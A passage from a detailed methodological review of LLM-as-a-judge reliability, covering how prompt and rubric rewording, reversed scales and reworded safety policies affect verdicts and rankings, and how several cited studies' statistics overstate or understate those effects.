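The prompts for scoring general quality differ more. The original prompt lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. One variant lists accuracy, completeness and whether the answer fully addresses the question, while another lists clarity, usefulness and appropriateness. An imaginative but incomplete story should score differently under these lists. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) is stricter and has a second model reject any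 paraphrase that adds or removes a requirement. These variants would fail that check, so their kappa of only 0.28 is weak evidence of the effect of wording alone.

Three annotators rated how similar the evaluation tasks were in each pair of prompts. The average rating was 76 out of 100, which suggests that the tasks were broadly similar but had some real differences.

The prompts for checking an answer against a reference are much more alike. All five require every fact in the reference to appear, allow extra information, forbid contradictions and treat a stated possibility as a definite answer. Agreement still averaged only 0.47, ranging from 0.20 for Qwen3-VL to 0.85 for GPT-oss-120B. It averaged 0.69 for a similarly close set of prompts that asked whether evidence supported an answer. Wording does affect these judges, but probably less than the overall average of 0.40 suggests.

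Choosing a better wording doesn't seem to solve the problem. On the three datasets with public human scores, the original prompt's correlation with those scores was within 0.02 of the best variant's, and the best variant differed between datasets. Subasic and colleagues also looked for prompt features, such as the role assigned to the judge or the layout of the criteria, that made different models agree more. No feature did so reliably once they controlled for the others.

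A comparison of GPT-4o with GPT-5.1 has been cited as evidence that newer models are also sensitive to wording, but it measures how often the two models agree with each other, not how stable either one is across wordings. The JudgeSense results for the two Gemini models are more relevant, and they suggest that at least some newer models have improved.

### Effects on model rankings

Changed verdicts matter less if they cancel out and leave the same model on top. To test this, Subasic and colleagues used one judge to rank four models under five wordings. They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. A value of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means as many pairs are reversed as preserved.

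| Task | Average Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Dialogue quality (DailyDialog) | 1.00 |
| Dialogue quality (Topical-Chat) | 0.83 |
| Dialogue quality (persona-based) | 0.80 |
| Summary quality (SummEval) | 0.64 |
| Correctness of answers (SQuAD v2) | 0.18 |

A tau of 0.18 means about 41% of model pairs swapped order between one wording and another. On SQuAD v2, a set of questions about short passages, GPT-4o ranked anywhere from first to third and Qwen3.6-Plus from first to last. On DailyDialog, the ranking never changed.

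This result is surprising at first, because the DailyDialog test used the general-quality prompts, whose criteria differ from one wording to the next. The correctness prompts used for SQuAD v2 were much closer in meaning and produced higher agreement on individual items. This is probably because rankings also depend on how far apart the models are. A few changed verdicts can reorder four models that answer nearly the same number of questions correctly, but hundreds may not change the ranking if one model is clearly better. The researchers used only 100 examples per task in each of three samples and didn't report how often the rankings changed when the same wording was run again, so some of the reversals on SQuAD v2 could be noise between closely matched models.

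*The Coin Flip Judge?*, a smaller experiment, used repetition to try to remove this noise. It compared two prompts on ten questions with two OpenAI models, running each combination 20 times and taking the most common verdict. The winner changed between prompts in 5 of 20 cases. However, the second prompt added step-by-step instructions, so it changed the procedure as well as the wording. The pairs of answers were also deliberately close in quality, which means that even the most common verdict over 20 runs can change by chance. With so few cases, the 25% figure is only a rough indication.

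### The case that prompt sensitivity is exaggerated

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the prompt sensitivity in earlier research came from rigid scoring. They gave seven models questions from six benchmarks, using 12 wordings for each, and scored the answers both with conventional methods and with a language model. The conventional methods compared the probabilities a model assigned to the answer options or looked for an answer in a fixed form. The language model judged whether the answer matched the reference answer.

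Rigid scoring can count a correct answer as wrong because of its form. One common method measures word overlap, so "fifty years" gets half marks when the reference says "50 years". If rewording the instruction leads a model to write numbers differently, its ability will appear to have changed.

On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of the model Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% under the conventional method, depending on how the instruction was worded, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When a judge scored the answers, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. For the four models that both methods could score, the average rank correlation between wordings rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On mathematics problems, where the conventional program already recognised equivalent expressions, the correlation was 0.96 with both methods. This supports the view that rigid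 matching caused much of the instability elsewhere.

But Hua and colleagues reworded the questions for the models being tested and kept the judge's instruction fixed. Their results show that a judge can remove instability caused by crude scoring, but not what happens when the judge's instruction changes. Bellibatlu and colleagues make this point in reply, and add that rigid matching can't inflate their own results because their judges choose from a small, fixed set of answers.

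That second point is mostly right, but one of Bellibatlu and colleagues' results shows the kind of problem Hua and colleagues describe. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared passages, 33% of its replies under one set of wordings contained no usable verdict, against 12% under the other. Replies without a usable verdict count as disagreements, so the apparent 0.158 drop in agreement partly reflects differences in formatting. Bellibatlu and colleagues acknowledge this, and they leave the case out of their averages because its repeat agreement is too low. On coherence, where rewording had its largest effect, almost every reply from every judge contained a usable verdict.

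The judge in Hua and colleagues' study also had an unusually easy task, since it was given the correct answer and only had to decide whether the model's answer matched. On ARC-Challenge, replacing Gemini 2.0 Flash with GPT-4o-mini as the judge barely changed the results. This is good evidence that judges are dependable at matching short answers, but we can infer little from it about how well they rate coherence, which has no reference answer.

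Even with careful scoring, the tested models were still somewhat sensitive to wording. Human annotators checked 50 questions per benchmark and found that correctness stayed the same across all 12 wordings for 86% of ARC-Challenge questions but only 52% of those in GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Requiring all 12 answers to match is a demanding test, because if each wording had an independent 5% chance of changing the outcome, only 54% of questions would pass. So Hua and colleagues are right that rewording changes a model's overall accuracy much less than earlier studies suggested, but it still changes some individual answers.

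In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) present a system that predicts which of ten language-model judges will agree with human experts on a given item, selects the most promising ones and averages their scores, weighted by predicted reliability. To test robustness, they removed the list of valid scores from the judges' prompt. About 30% of the scores moved by one point. They nevertheless called the system "highly robust", mainly because agreement with human scores usually stayed the same. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, 439 of 495 scores either matched the human score under both prompts or differed from it under both.

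This measure records only whether the judge matches the human score, so it can hide large changes in the judge's own scores. If a human gives a summary 5 and the judge gives it 2 under one prompt and 3 under the other, the judge matches the human neither time, and the item counts as stable. Even so, 11% of the items changed. Li and colleagues also used scores from the second prompt to retrain the part of the system that predicts each judge's reliability, so their finding that an average of 3.5 of the 4 selected judges stayed the same describes a system that had already adapted to the new prompt. Someone who edits a prompt without retraining may see less stability.

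The 30% figure is close to the JudgeSense result for coherence, where the typical judge gave a different score to 24% of summaries after rewording. Li and colleagues don't report how often scores changed when the prompt stayed the same, so some of their 30% is probably noise. The two studies differ mainly on whether one-point changes matter. These changes may not matter to someone who averages several judges over hundreds of summaries, but they do matter to someone who rejects every summary that scores below 4.

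### Polling several wordings

If no single wording is reliably best, a user can run several and combine the scores. Subasic and colleagues tested this with five wordings and four ways of combining the scores. The first takes the most common score and the second takes the average. The third, which they call plurality voting, accepts a score only if more than half of the wordings agree on it and otherwise drops the item. The fourth does the same but uses the average instead of dropping the item.

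For example, the scores 4, 4, 4, 2 and 5 produce an agreed score of 4, because three of the five match. The scores 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5 produce no agreed score, so plurality voting drops the item, while the fourth method gives it the average, 3.4.

The table shows each method's correlation with human scores, with the original prompt on its own for comparison.

| Dataset | Original prompt | Most common score | Average | Plurality, other items dropped | Plurality, otherwise average |
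|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upheld | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Topical-Chat | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| LLM-Arena | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

Plurality voting has the highest correlation on all three datasets, and Subasic and colleagues recommend it. But it excludes items that never reach an agreed score, which made up 41% of items on tasks with rating scales. The judge is probably least certain about these items, so excluding them should raise the correlation even if none of the remaining verdicts improves.

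The fourth method allows a fairer comparison because it keeps every item. It beats simple averaging on Upheld (0.61 against 0.54) but does worse on Topical-Chat (0.51 against 0.55) and LLM-Arena (0.52 against 0.54). These results give little reason to prefer voting to averaging when every item needs a score. Dropping items can still be useful if a human reviews them, because disagreement between wordings may indicate which verdicts need checking.

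Averaging improves on the original prompt by 0.05 to 0.12, but the improvement may not come from the different wordings. Five calls provide more information than one, and averaging gives finer scores than whole numbers, as it did for G-EVAL. A fair test would compare five wordings with five runs of a single wording, at a temperature high enough for those runs to differ. Subasic and colleagues didn't run this comparison, and they acknowledge that some of the gain may come from repeated judging.

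Taking a majority vote over repeated runs of a single prompt makes verdicts more stable. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, one run at temperature 1 matched the majority verdict of 50 runs 86.6% of the time. A vote over 3 runs matched it about 90% of the time, and a vote over 11 runs about 95%. The experiment didn't compare the verdicts with human ones, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement in the table would have come from repeating one prompt.

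Neither approach removes a consistent bias, such as a preference for long answers. Subasic and colleagues found that combining wordings gave more reliable results than combining different models, but one model's results may be consistent and still contain the same mistakes.

### Reducing the number of calls

Judging an item with all five wordings takes five calls instead of one. To reduce the number of calls, Subasic and colleagues trained a small classifier that reads the item and the judge's instruction and predicts whether the first verdict will match the eventual consensus. If it predicts a match, the system keeps the first verdict. Otherwise, it runs more wordings. They report that this cuts the average number of calls from five to about two while reproducing 86% of the decisions that all five wordings would give.

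The figure of two calls appears to be too low. The classifier recognises 69.4% of the items whose first verdict matches the consensus. When it sends an item for more calls, the item needs 4.25 calls on average. Subasic and colleagues therefore calculate

0.694 × 1 + 0.306 × 4.25 ≈ 1.99.

This treats 69.4% as the share of all items that stop after one call. But it is only the share of stable items that do so, and on rating scales the first verdict matches the consensus just 44% of the time. The classifier also wrongly stops after one call on about 15% of the remaining items. The share that stops early is therefore

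0.44 × 0.694 + 0.56 × 0.15 ≈ 0.39,

and the average number of calls is

0.39 × 1 + 0.61 × 4.25 ≈ 2.98.

On rating scales, the saving is closer to 40% than to the reported 60%. It may be even smaller, since the items that the classifier sends for more calls probably take the longest to reach a consensus. On yes/no tasks, the first verdict matches the consensus 94.7% of the time, so about two calls is realistic, but polling changes few verdicts there.

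## What happens when the criteria themselves are reworded

Rewording the criteria is a harder test than rewording the instruction, because the criteria determine which verdict is correct. The judge has to ignore rewordings that keep the meaning but notice those that change it, even by a single word. Suppose a policy requires an agent to confirm every payment with the user. Rewriting this as "no payment may go out until the user has confirmed it" should leave every verdict the same. But if "every payment" becomes "every large payment", an agent that sent five pounds without asking no longer breaks the rule, and a judge that still answers "unsafe" is wrong.

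Weng and colleagues turn this requirement into three principles for safety judges. Rewording a policy without changing its meaning shouldn't change verdicts more often than rerunning the judge does. Relaxing the policy should move verdicts from "unsafe" to "safe", and a larger relaxation should move more of them. Any remaining instability should occur mainly on records that people also disagree about.

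### The rewrites

A language model that wasn't among the judges wrote the rewrites. The table shows how each type of rewrite changes the clause "The agent must not share private information without verified authorization".

| Rewrite | Effect on the clause | Should verdicts change? |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | Puts the private information first and makes the verb passive | No |
| Synonyms | "The agent is prohibited from disclosing confidential data without confirmed consent" | No |
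| Exception first | Allows authorised sharing, then calls the rest a violation | No |
| Weaker force | Changes "must not" to "should avoid" and asks only for a "reasonable indication" of authorisation | Some, towards "safe" |
| Safe case first | Describes proper behaviour, then says what indicates unsafe behaviour | Some borderline ones |
| Added metadata | Attaches a version number and a review date | No |

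The three annotators who certified the syntax, synonym and exception-first rewrites as equivalent also checked the "weaker force" and "safe case first" rewrites, which were meant to shift the policy slightly. They found that 30% of these preserved the policy on all six points of comparison, which makes them equivalent by the study's own standard.

Changes of form are also harder to separate from changes of substance than the table suggests. In the exception-first example, sharing is "acceptable" with authorisation and "constitutes a violation" without it. In the safe-case-first example, the agent acts "appropriately" when it verifies authorisation, and sharing without verification "indicates unsafe behavior". The two wordings are nearly the same, but Weng and colleagues count only the second as a change of meaning, because it can alter the default verdict when the evidence is incomplete.

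The synonym example is questionable too. Suppose a company authorises an agent to send an employee's file to an insurer, but the employee hasn't consented. The original clause allows this, while the rewrite, which requires "consent", arguably forbids it.

### Effects on verdicts

The study used two collections of agent records, ASSEBench and R-Judge, which covers 27 risk scenarios. GPT-5.4-mini judged 300 records from ASSEBench and 200 from R-Judge, and the other judges evaluated smaller samples. Ambiguous records, whose strict and lenient human labels differ, make up only about 10% of ASSEBench, but the researchers deliberately included a larger share in the sample. Each judge evaluated each record in its sample three times with the original policy and once with each of five rewrites, all at temperature zero.

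Four of the judges are small models of the kind companies use for routine safety checks, and GPT-5.6-sol is much stronger. All figures in the table are percentages. The rewrite columns show the share of verdicts that changed beyond the judge's noise. The last column shows the total share that changed when the whole policy went from strict to lenient.

| Judge | Noise | Syntax | Synonyms | Exception first | Average of these three | Weaker force | Safe case first | Strict to lenient |
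|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8 | 1.3 | −0.6 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 61.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7 | 3.5 | 1.1 | 6.4 | 3.6 | 4.9 | 6.8 | 32.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 9.1 | 3.5 | −2.5 | 3.0 | 70.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1 | 10.4 | 5.8 | 6.6 | 7.6 | 6.1 | 9.7 | 35.0 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3 | 0.0 | −1.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 59.0 |

Equivalent rewrites of the criteria had a statistically significant average effect on Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. Before the study, the researchers set 5 percentage points as the smallest effect that matters in practice, and only Gemini's average effect exceeded it.

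Moving exceptions to the front had the largest effect on Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, but no significant effect on either GPT model. Weng and colleagues nevertheless call this a universal weakness. They also report 9.1% as the maximum effect of an equivalent rewrite, although changing the syntax had a larger effect on Gemini 3 Flash (10.4%).

In one case, an agent found public-health information online and published a paraphrase on a blog. People had labelled this safe under both the strict and the lenient standard. DeepSeek-V3.2 also labelled it "safe" in all three runs with the original policy and again after the syntax change. After the synonym and exception-first rewrites, it labelled the case "unsafe", with the rationale that the agent hadn't verified its right to republish copyrighted material. The researchers suspect that certain phrases in a policy lead the judge to look for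 missing permission. This is plausible, but the rationale a model writes with its verdict is weak evidence of what caused the verdict.

Adding a version number and a review date to the policy changed between 2.5% and 10.5% of the four smaller judges' verdicts, including changes due to noise. Nine of DeepSeek-V3.2's ten changes went from "safe" to "unsafe", whereas noise alone should push verdicts about equally in both directions. This imbalance suggests the metadata had an effect, even though the 5% of verdicts that changed exactly matched the model's noise rate. Claude Haiku 4.5 (seven changes to none) and GPT-5.4-mini (16 to 5) also switched more verdicts to "unsafe" than to "safe". Official-looking additions may make a policy seem stricter.

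When the criteria were reworded without changing their meaning, GPT-5.6-sol changed no more verdicts than its run-to-run noise would explain. This is encouraging, but the method could hide a small effect. The study compares each reworded run with the majority verdict of the three original runs, but it measures noise by comparing single runs with each other. Single runs differ from each other more often than from a majority, so subtracting this noise overcorrects.

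For example, suppose a judge gives the less common verdict on a record 20% of the time under either wording. Two single runs differ 32% of the time, while a single run differs from the majority 26% of the time, so the estimated effect is −6 percentage points even though the true effect is zero. This error can reach half the noise rate, which is about 3 points for GPT-5.6-sol, so the model's true effect could be around 2% rather than −0.8%.

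### Form compared with substance

Weng and colleagues' figures show that judges respond much more to large changes of substance than to changes of form, although the paper concludes that they respond to both "with comparable strength" and can't distinguish them. After subtracting noise, switching from the strict to the lenient policy changed about 4.5 times as many of Gemini 3 Flash's verdicts as rewording the policy without changing its meaning. The ratio is about 9 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 19 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 50 for GPT-5.4-mini, although the last is imprecise because its denominator is very small. Of the 516 verdicts that the five judges changed after the switch, 515 went from "unsafe" to "safe". Judges that couldn't distinguish substance from form would not change their verdicts so consistently in one direction.

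The claim is better supported for small changes of substance. The weaker-force and safe-case-first rewrites changed an average of 7.9% of Gemini 3 Flash's verdicts, about the same as the 7.6% for equivalent rewrites. They changed fewer of DeepSeek-V3.2's verdicts than equivalent rewrites did (0.3% against 3.5%).

Nobody knows how many verdicts ought to change when "must not" becomes "should avoid". If few records lie near the threshold, even a perfect judge will change few verdicts. The direction of the changes is more informative than their number. After the safe-case-first rewrite, three of the four smaller judges shifted significantly towards "safe", which is the expected direction if a judge is sensitive to the change in meaning.

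Another problem is that the judges changed verdicts on clear records in response to the lenient policy. A judge that agreed with the human labels would change its verdict only on ambiguous records. GPT-5.4-mini changed 59% of its verdicts on clear records and 70% on ambiguous ones, while Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 31% and 34%. Across the four smaller judges, 71% of the changes were on clear records.

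These changes aren't necessarily errors, because the judges' two policies may be further apart than the standards the human labellers used. Under the strict policy, the judge should answer "unsafe" whenever it is in doubt, and under the lenient one it should lean towards "safe". Still, although the verdicts changed in the right direction, they did so at similar rates on clear and ambiguous records. This suggests that the verdicts depended more on the policy's general lean than on how close each record was to the threshold, so the judges may not have changed the right ones.

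### "Unreasonable" flips

Weng and colleagues call a verdict flip unreasonable if it follows an equivalent rewrite of the criteria and concerns a clear record. Unreasonable flips made up 18% to 43% of all flips for the four smaller judges and 31% for GPT-5.6-sol. They take the 31% as evidence that even a frontier model fails their test.

This share is weak evidence of how wording affects GPT-5.6-sol, because it includes the judge's noise and depends on the mix of records and rewrites. Two thirds of the model's ASSEBench records were clear, and three of the five rewrites were equivalent. If its flips were pure noise, spread evenly over the records and rewrites, 2/3 × 3/5 = 40% of them would count as unreasonable, which is more than the observed 31%. GPT-5.6-sol does sometimes give contradictory verdicts on clear records, which matters to users, but rerunning the same prompt would probably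 produce similar contradictions.

The share can also make a very good judge look bad. If a judge changed only one verdict in the entire test, on a clear record after a synonym change, its unreasonable share would be 100%.

### The Policy Invariance Score

The researchers combine their measurements into a Policy Invariance Score, where 1 is perfect:

score = 1 − 5 × (0.4E + 0.3(1 − D) + 0.3U).

E is the effect of equivalent rewrites after subtracting noise, with negative values set to zero. D is the share of strict-to-lenient changes that go in the expected direction, and U is the share that is unreasonable. If the result is negative, the score is zero.

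For Claude Haiku 4.5, E is 0.036, D is 1 and U is 0.31, so the three terms in the bracket are 0.014, 0 and 0.093, which add up to 0.107. Multiplying this sum by 5 and subtracting the result from 1 gives 0.46 (the published figure is 0.47 because of rounding). The unreasonable share accounts for 87% of the deduction and the direct measurement of rewording for 13%. GPT-5.6-sol scores 0.54, which the researchers label "fragile", and the unreasonable share accounts for its whole deduction.

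GPT-5.4-mini has the highest score, 0.70, but half of its ASSEBench records were clear, compared with two thirds for GPT-5.6-sol. If two thirds had been clear for GPT-5.4-mini too, its unreasonable share would rise from 18% to roughly 28%, assuming its flips on clear records were spread evenly over the five rewrites. Its score would then be about 0.55, almost the same as GPT-5.6-sol's.

The score can also be higher for the judge that equivalent rewrites affect more, even when both judges evaluated the same records. In a test with a second policy, equivalent rewrites had an effect of 6.1% on GPT-5.4-mini and 0.5% on Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5.4-mini still scored higher (0.64 against 0.57) because its unreasonable share was 16%, compared with 28% for Haiku.

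D adds little because it records only the direction of the changes, not their number. A judge that changed one verdict out of 200 in the expected direction would score as well on D as one that changed 120. The score therefore does not reflect the principle that a larger relaxation should have a larger effect.

Weng and colleagues also stress that judges' scores differ by more than a factor of 20, from 0.70 down to 0.03. The lowest score is for Gemini 3 Flash when every malformed reply counts as a flip. The ratio is this large because the score uses a multiplier of 5, which they chose so that the worst result would be near zero. Without the multiplier, the same judges would score 0.94 and 0.81.

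The separate measurements are more useful than the combined score. Weng and colleagues propose publishing them on a Judge Card, which also lists the model version, the test date, the policy, the output settings, the noise rate and the number of malformed replies. Such a card could show that GPT-5.6-sol is noisy but has no measurable response to rewording, which its combined score of 0.54 obscures.

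### Other policies and later runs

A judge's sensitivity to rewording on one policy poorly predicts its sensitivity on another. The researchers later repeated their original test, ran it on a third collection of records, ATBench, and then tried the second policy, which follows ASSEBench's own list of risks. The table gives the average effect of equivalent rewrites, in percentage points after subtracting noise.

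| Judge | Original test | Later repeat | ATBench | Second policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.1 | 1.9 | −0.9 | 6.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.6 | 3.2 | 1.7 | 1.9 |

Only DeepSeek-V3.2 gave similar results throughout, though its Policy Invariance Score rose from 0.28 to 0.48 when the researchers repeated the same test, mostly because its unreasonable share fell from 43% to 29%. Gemini 3 Flash's figure more than halved in that repeat, possibly because Google had updated the model. GPT-5.4-mini went from the least affected judge to the most affected when the policy changed. Someone choosing a judge should test it on the policy they plan to use, and test it again after an update.

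Moving exceptions to the front had a more persistent effect. In the repeat, the effect was 5.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 9.5% for DeepSeek-V3.2. With the second policy, it was still 7.2% for DeepSeek but fell to 1.6% for Haiku.

Different judges tended to change their verdicts on different records, so a majority vote might be steadier than any single judge. Weng and colleagues prove that if three judges flip independently with an average probability u, their majority flips with probability at most 3u². Here u is the probability that a judge flips, but they substitute the unreasonable share, which is a proportion of flips that have already happened, and get an unhelpful limit of 37%. On clear records, the smaller judges changed roughly 4% to 10% of their verdicts after an equivalent rewrite, and setting u to 8% gives a limit of about 2%. The researchers haven't tested such a panel, and its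 judges wouldn't be fully independent.

### Reversing the scale

Rubrics often attach numbers to descriptions, such as "5 = excellent". The numbers are arbitrary, so a judge that follows the descriptions should work equally well with "1 = excellent". Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, reversed only the numbering and converted the new scores back by subtracting them from 6 on a five-point scale or 11 on a ten-point scale. They also ran the normal rubric twice so they could subtract the judge's noise, as JudgeSense did.

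Seven judges scored texts from five benchmarks, making 35 combinations of judge and benchmark. In 34 of them, reversing the scale lowered agreement by more than noise could explain, and in 30 it lowered agreement by more than 0.02. The remaining combination, GPT-5.4 on a benchmark of objectively right and wrong answers, showed no effect.

Without the correction for noise, Gemma-4-31B and GPT-5.4 would look about equally sensitive to reversal. On news summaries, Gemma's normal and reversed scores matched 80.8% of the time, and GPT-5.4's matched 81.9%. But when the rubric stayed the same, Gemma's repeated scores matched 97.7% of the time and GPT-5.4's only 86.2%. Reversal therefore lowered agreement by about 17 percentage points for Gemma and about 4 for GPT-5.4.

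Averaging several runs would reduce the noise in GPT-5.4's judgments, but most of Gemma's dependence on the numbering would remain, so Gemma needs a different remedy.

For six of the seven judges, reversal affected summary ratings most for coherence or relevance and least for whether the summary matched its source. Kim and colleagues suggest that judges rely less on the numbers when they can check a text against something. This explanation fits the JudgeSense results, in which coherence ratings were also the least stable. But it doesn't account for all of Kim and colleagues' own data, because safety judgements changed a lot even though their criteria were fairly explicit.

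To avoid choosing one direction arbitrarily, Kim and colleagues propose scoring each text with both rubrics and averaging the two scores. Compared with a single normal run, averaging raised agreement with human ratings in 13 of 14 tests and raised accuracy in 17 of 21 tests where the scores decided which of two answers was better. These gains suggest that reversal mostly shifted scores slightly. If judges had often kept answering "5" for excellent texts when 5 meant very poor, those texts would have averaged 3 and agreement with people would have fallen.

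However, most of the improvement doesn't seem to come from combining the two directions. Kim and colleagues compared one run in each direction with two runs in the same direction, the kind of control that Subasic and colleagues' polling experiment lacked. They tested four judges on all five benchmarks, and mixing directions didn't clearly beat both two normal runs and two reversed runs in any of the 20 cases. On RewardBench, which tests helpfulness and safety, Gemma-4-31B was 2.84 percentage points more accurate with mixed directions than with two normal runs, but only 0.19 points more accurate than with two reversed runs. The reversed rubric worked better than the normal one for that judge and benchmark.

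The labels for yes/no verdicts can cause similar trouble. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested whether four content moderators erred mainly by flagging harmless text or by missing harmful text. On three benchmarks, paraphrasing the policy instruction left the main type of error unchanged in 11 of 12 cases. Swapping the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" reversed it in four cases, all involving the small models Gemma-2-9B and OLMo-2-7B. This measure is coarse because many individual verdicts can change without altering which type of error is more common.

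Negative criteria can also lead a judge to give a verdict that contradicts its own reasoning. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, describe a medical criterion that an answer meets only if it doesn't ask the user for more information. They gave the judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, an answer consisting entirely of such requests. The judge correctly explained that the answer should fail, but made a mistake in converting that conclusion into the required output and marked the criterion as met.

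### Average agreement and altered answers

Rewriting an entire rubric may barely change how well judges agree with people on average. Han and Kim had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite the criteria of three benchmarks without adding requirements, and five judges scored the same items with both versions. Agreement between the judges' combined scores and human labels changed by less than 0.01 on each benchmark. Individual verdicts may still have changed in ways that cancelled out, as they did in Yorke's reruns.

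Two other studies of rubric-based judging keep the criteria fixed and change the answer, so they test whether a judge notices the change. *RubricRobustness* (Sharma, Kenstler and Liu, 2026) negated sentences, deleted sentences at random or added irrelevant ones in answers from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, and WildBench, a more general benchmark. Scores dropped sharply as the share of negated sentences rose, with slopes of about −0.38 on HealthBench and −0.55 on WildBench. Irrelevant additions had much less effect, and often had to affect more than 35% of the sentences before the score fell by a quarter.

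The judge's weak response to irrelevant text may not be a flaw. If the only criterion in a rubric is that an answer recommends seeing a doctor, an answer that does so still meets it after three sentences about the weather are added. A judge that lowered the score would be applying a criterion that isn't in the rubric.

Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, had Qwen 2.5-72B grade students' short science answers. Of the alterations they tried, replacing words with synonyms reduced agreement with human grades the most. The synonyms were in the students' answers, and some of them changed the meaning, so this result isn't clear evidence that judges are sensitive to wording. In one example, software turned "The motor will go on" into "The alarm will go off", and the judge correctly marked the new answer wrong.

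That study's result on the number of possible grades was clearer. When the judge chose among five categories, such as "contradictory" and "irrelevant", instead of between correct and incorrect, accuracy fell from 76% to 57% and kappa fell from 0.51 to 0.34.

Deng and colleagues then ran the judge ten times on each answer and accepted a grade only if enough runs agreed. With two categories, raising the required agreement from 55% to 95% increased the accuracy of accepted grades from 77.4% to 81.1%, and 85.6% of the answers still received an accepted grade. With five categories, accuracy rose from 59.3% to 64.1%, but only 54% of the answers received an accepted grade.

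The judge also sometimes gave credit for answers that students hadn't written. When the researchers replaced each answer with the word "solution", it marked 4.6% correct and another 5% partly correct. In one case it praised an explanation that appeared only in the reference answer.

In all of these tests, the prompt used 0 for "correct" and higher numbers for the other grades, although a higher mark usually means a better answer. Given Kim and colleagues' findings on reversed scales, this numbering may have affected the judge's accuracy, but Deng and colleagues didn't try the other order.

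## Criteria that are ignored, incomplete or contradictory

A judge can give the same verdict however its criteria are worded, even if the verdict doesn't follow from them. The judge may largely ignore the criteria. The criteria may not settle the case, so the judge has to add an assumption. Or two criteria may conflict, so that every possible response breaks one. Tests that reword the criteria can therefore miss all three faults.

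### Criteria that the judge ignores

If a judge paid no attention to the answers it was judging, someone could predict its verdicts without seeing those answers. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, tried this with HealthBench, whose criteria clinicians wrote for individual medical conversations. Qwen2.5-7B judged whether answers from four models met each criterion. The researchers then trained a classifier to predict the verdicts from the text of the criterion alone. It reached a balanced accuracy of 0.80 to 0.88, where guessing gives 0.5. (Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on "met" and "not met", so always predicting the commoner verdict earns nothing.)

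This doesn't show that the judge ignored the answers, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. Suppose 90% of answers meet an easy criterion and 10% meet a hard one. A classifier that can tell the two criteria apart will predict a perfect judge's verdicts 90% of the time. Criteria that received "not met" were longer on average, which fits this explanation, since longer criteria tend to ask for more. Bagaria and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty could explain the result, but their claim that the correct label "should not be recoverable from the rubric alone" is too strong.

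Their next experiment tests sensitivity more directly. For each of 493 criteria, Mistral-7B wrote one answer meant to meet the criterion and one meant to violate it, and the researchers inspected the pairs by hand. Qwen2.5-7B then judged both answers.

| Answer meant to meet the criterion | Answer meant to violate it | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met | Not met | 186 | 37.7% |
| Not met | Met | 88 | 17.8% |
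| Met | Met | 107 | 21.7% |
| Not met | Not met | 112 | 22.7% |

Only the first row is the correct outcome. A judge that tossed a coin for each answer would put about 25% of pairs in each row, so 37.7% is poor. The judge was right on 60% of individual answers.

The judge may not be responsible for all of these errors. Mistral-7B is a small model too, and some of its answers may not have met or violated the criterion as intended, despite the inspection. The researchers also ran every query at a temperature of 1, which adds a lot of noise. Their figures don't separate that noise from the judge's failure to read the answer.

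In a third experiment, Mistral-7B reversed the criterion while the answer stayed the same. The verdict reversed for only 16.8% of 1,000 answers from Gemma and 32.2% of those from Llama. But in nearly all the other cases the judge answered "not met" both times, which can be correct. If the original criterion is "tells the user to call an ambulance" and the reversed one is "tells the user not to call an ambulance", an answer that never mentions ambulances meets neither. The judge said that both criteria were met, which is impossible, for only 0.8% of Gemma's answers and 3.1% of Llama's. The low reversal rates are therefore much weaker evidence than the result for reversed answers.

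Bagaria and colleagues write that their findings are "not a model capacity limitation", but they tested only one judge, Qwen2.5-7B. It is small and old by the standards of late 2026, and stronger judges clearly do respond to their criteria, as they did when Weng and colleagues relaxed the safety policy. The 37.7% figure is a good reason to test small judges before using them, but it shouldn't be applied to judges in general.

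### Rubrics that don't determine a winner

A judge may apply its criteria carefully and still be unable to determine which answer is better. Suppose a user asks how to clear a blocked drain. Answer A explains at length which chemicals must never be mixed, while answer B recommends a strong cleaner in one sentence with no warning. If the rubric's two criteria are that answers should be safe and concise, A is better on safety and B is better on concision.

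To pick a winner, the judge has to decide how much each criterion counts. Let w be the weight on safety and 1 − w the weight on concision, and score each criterion +1 if it favours A and −1 if it favours B. A's overall lead is then

w × 1 + (1 − w) × (−1) = 2w − 1.

A leads by 0.4 if safety has a weight of 0.7, and B leads by 0.4 if safety has a weight of 0.3. The rubric allows both weights, so it doesn't determine which one wins.

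Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, use the term "silent value completion" for when a judge picks a winner in such a case without stating the assumption it needed. They say a rubric supports a winner only if every weighting it permits favours the same answer. They check this by calculating A's smallest and largest possible leads. A wins if both are above zero, and B wins if both are below zero. Otherwise, there is no supported winner. If the drain rubric also required safety to carry at least 60% of the weight, A's lead would range from 0.2 to 1, so A would win.

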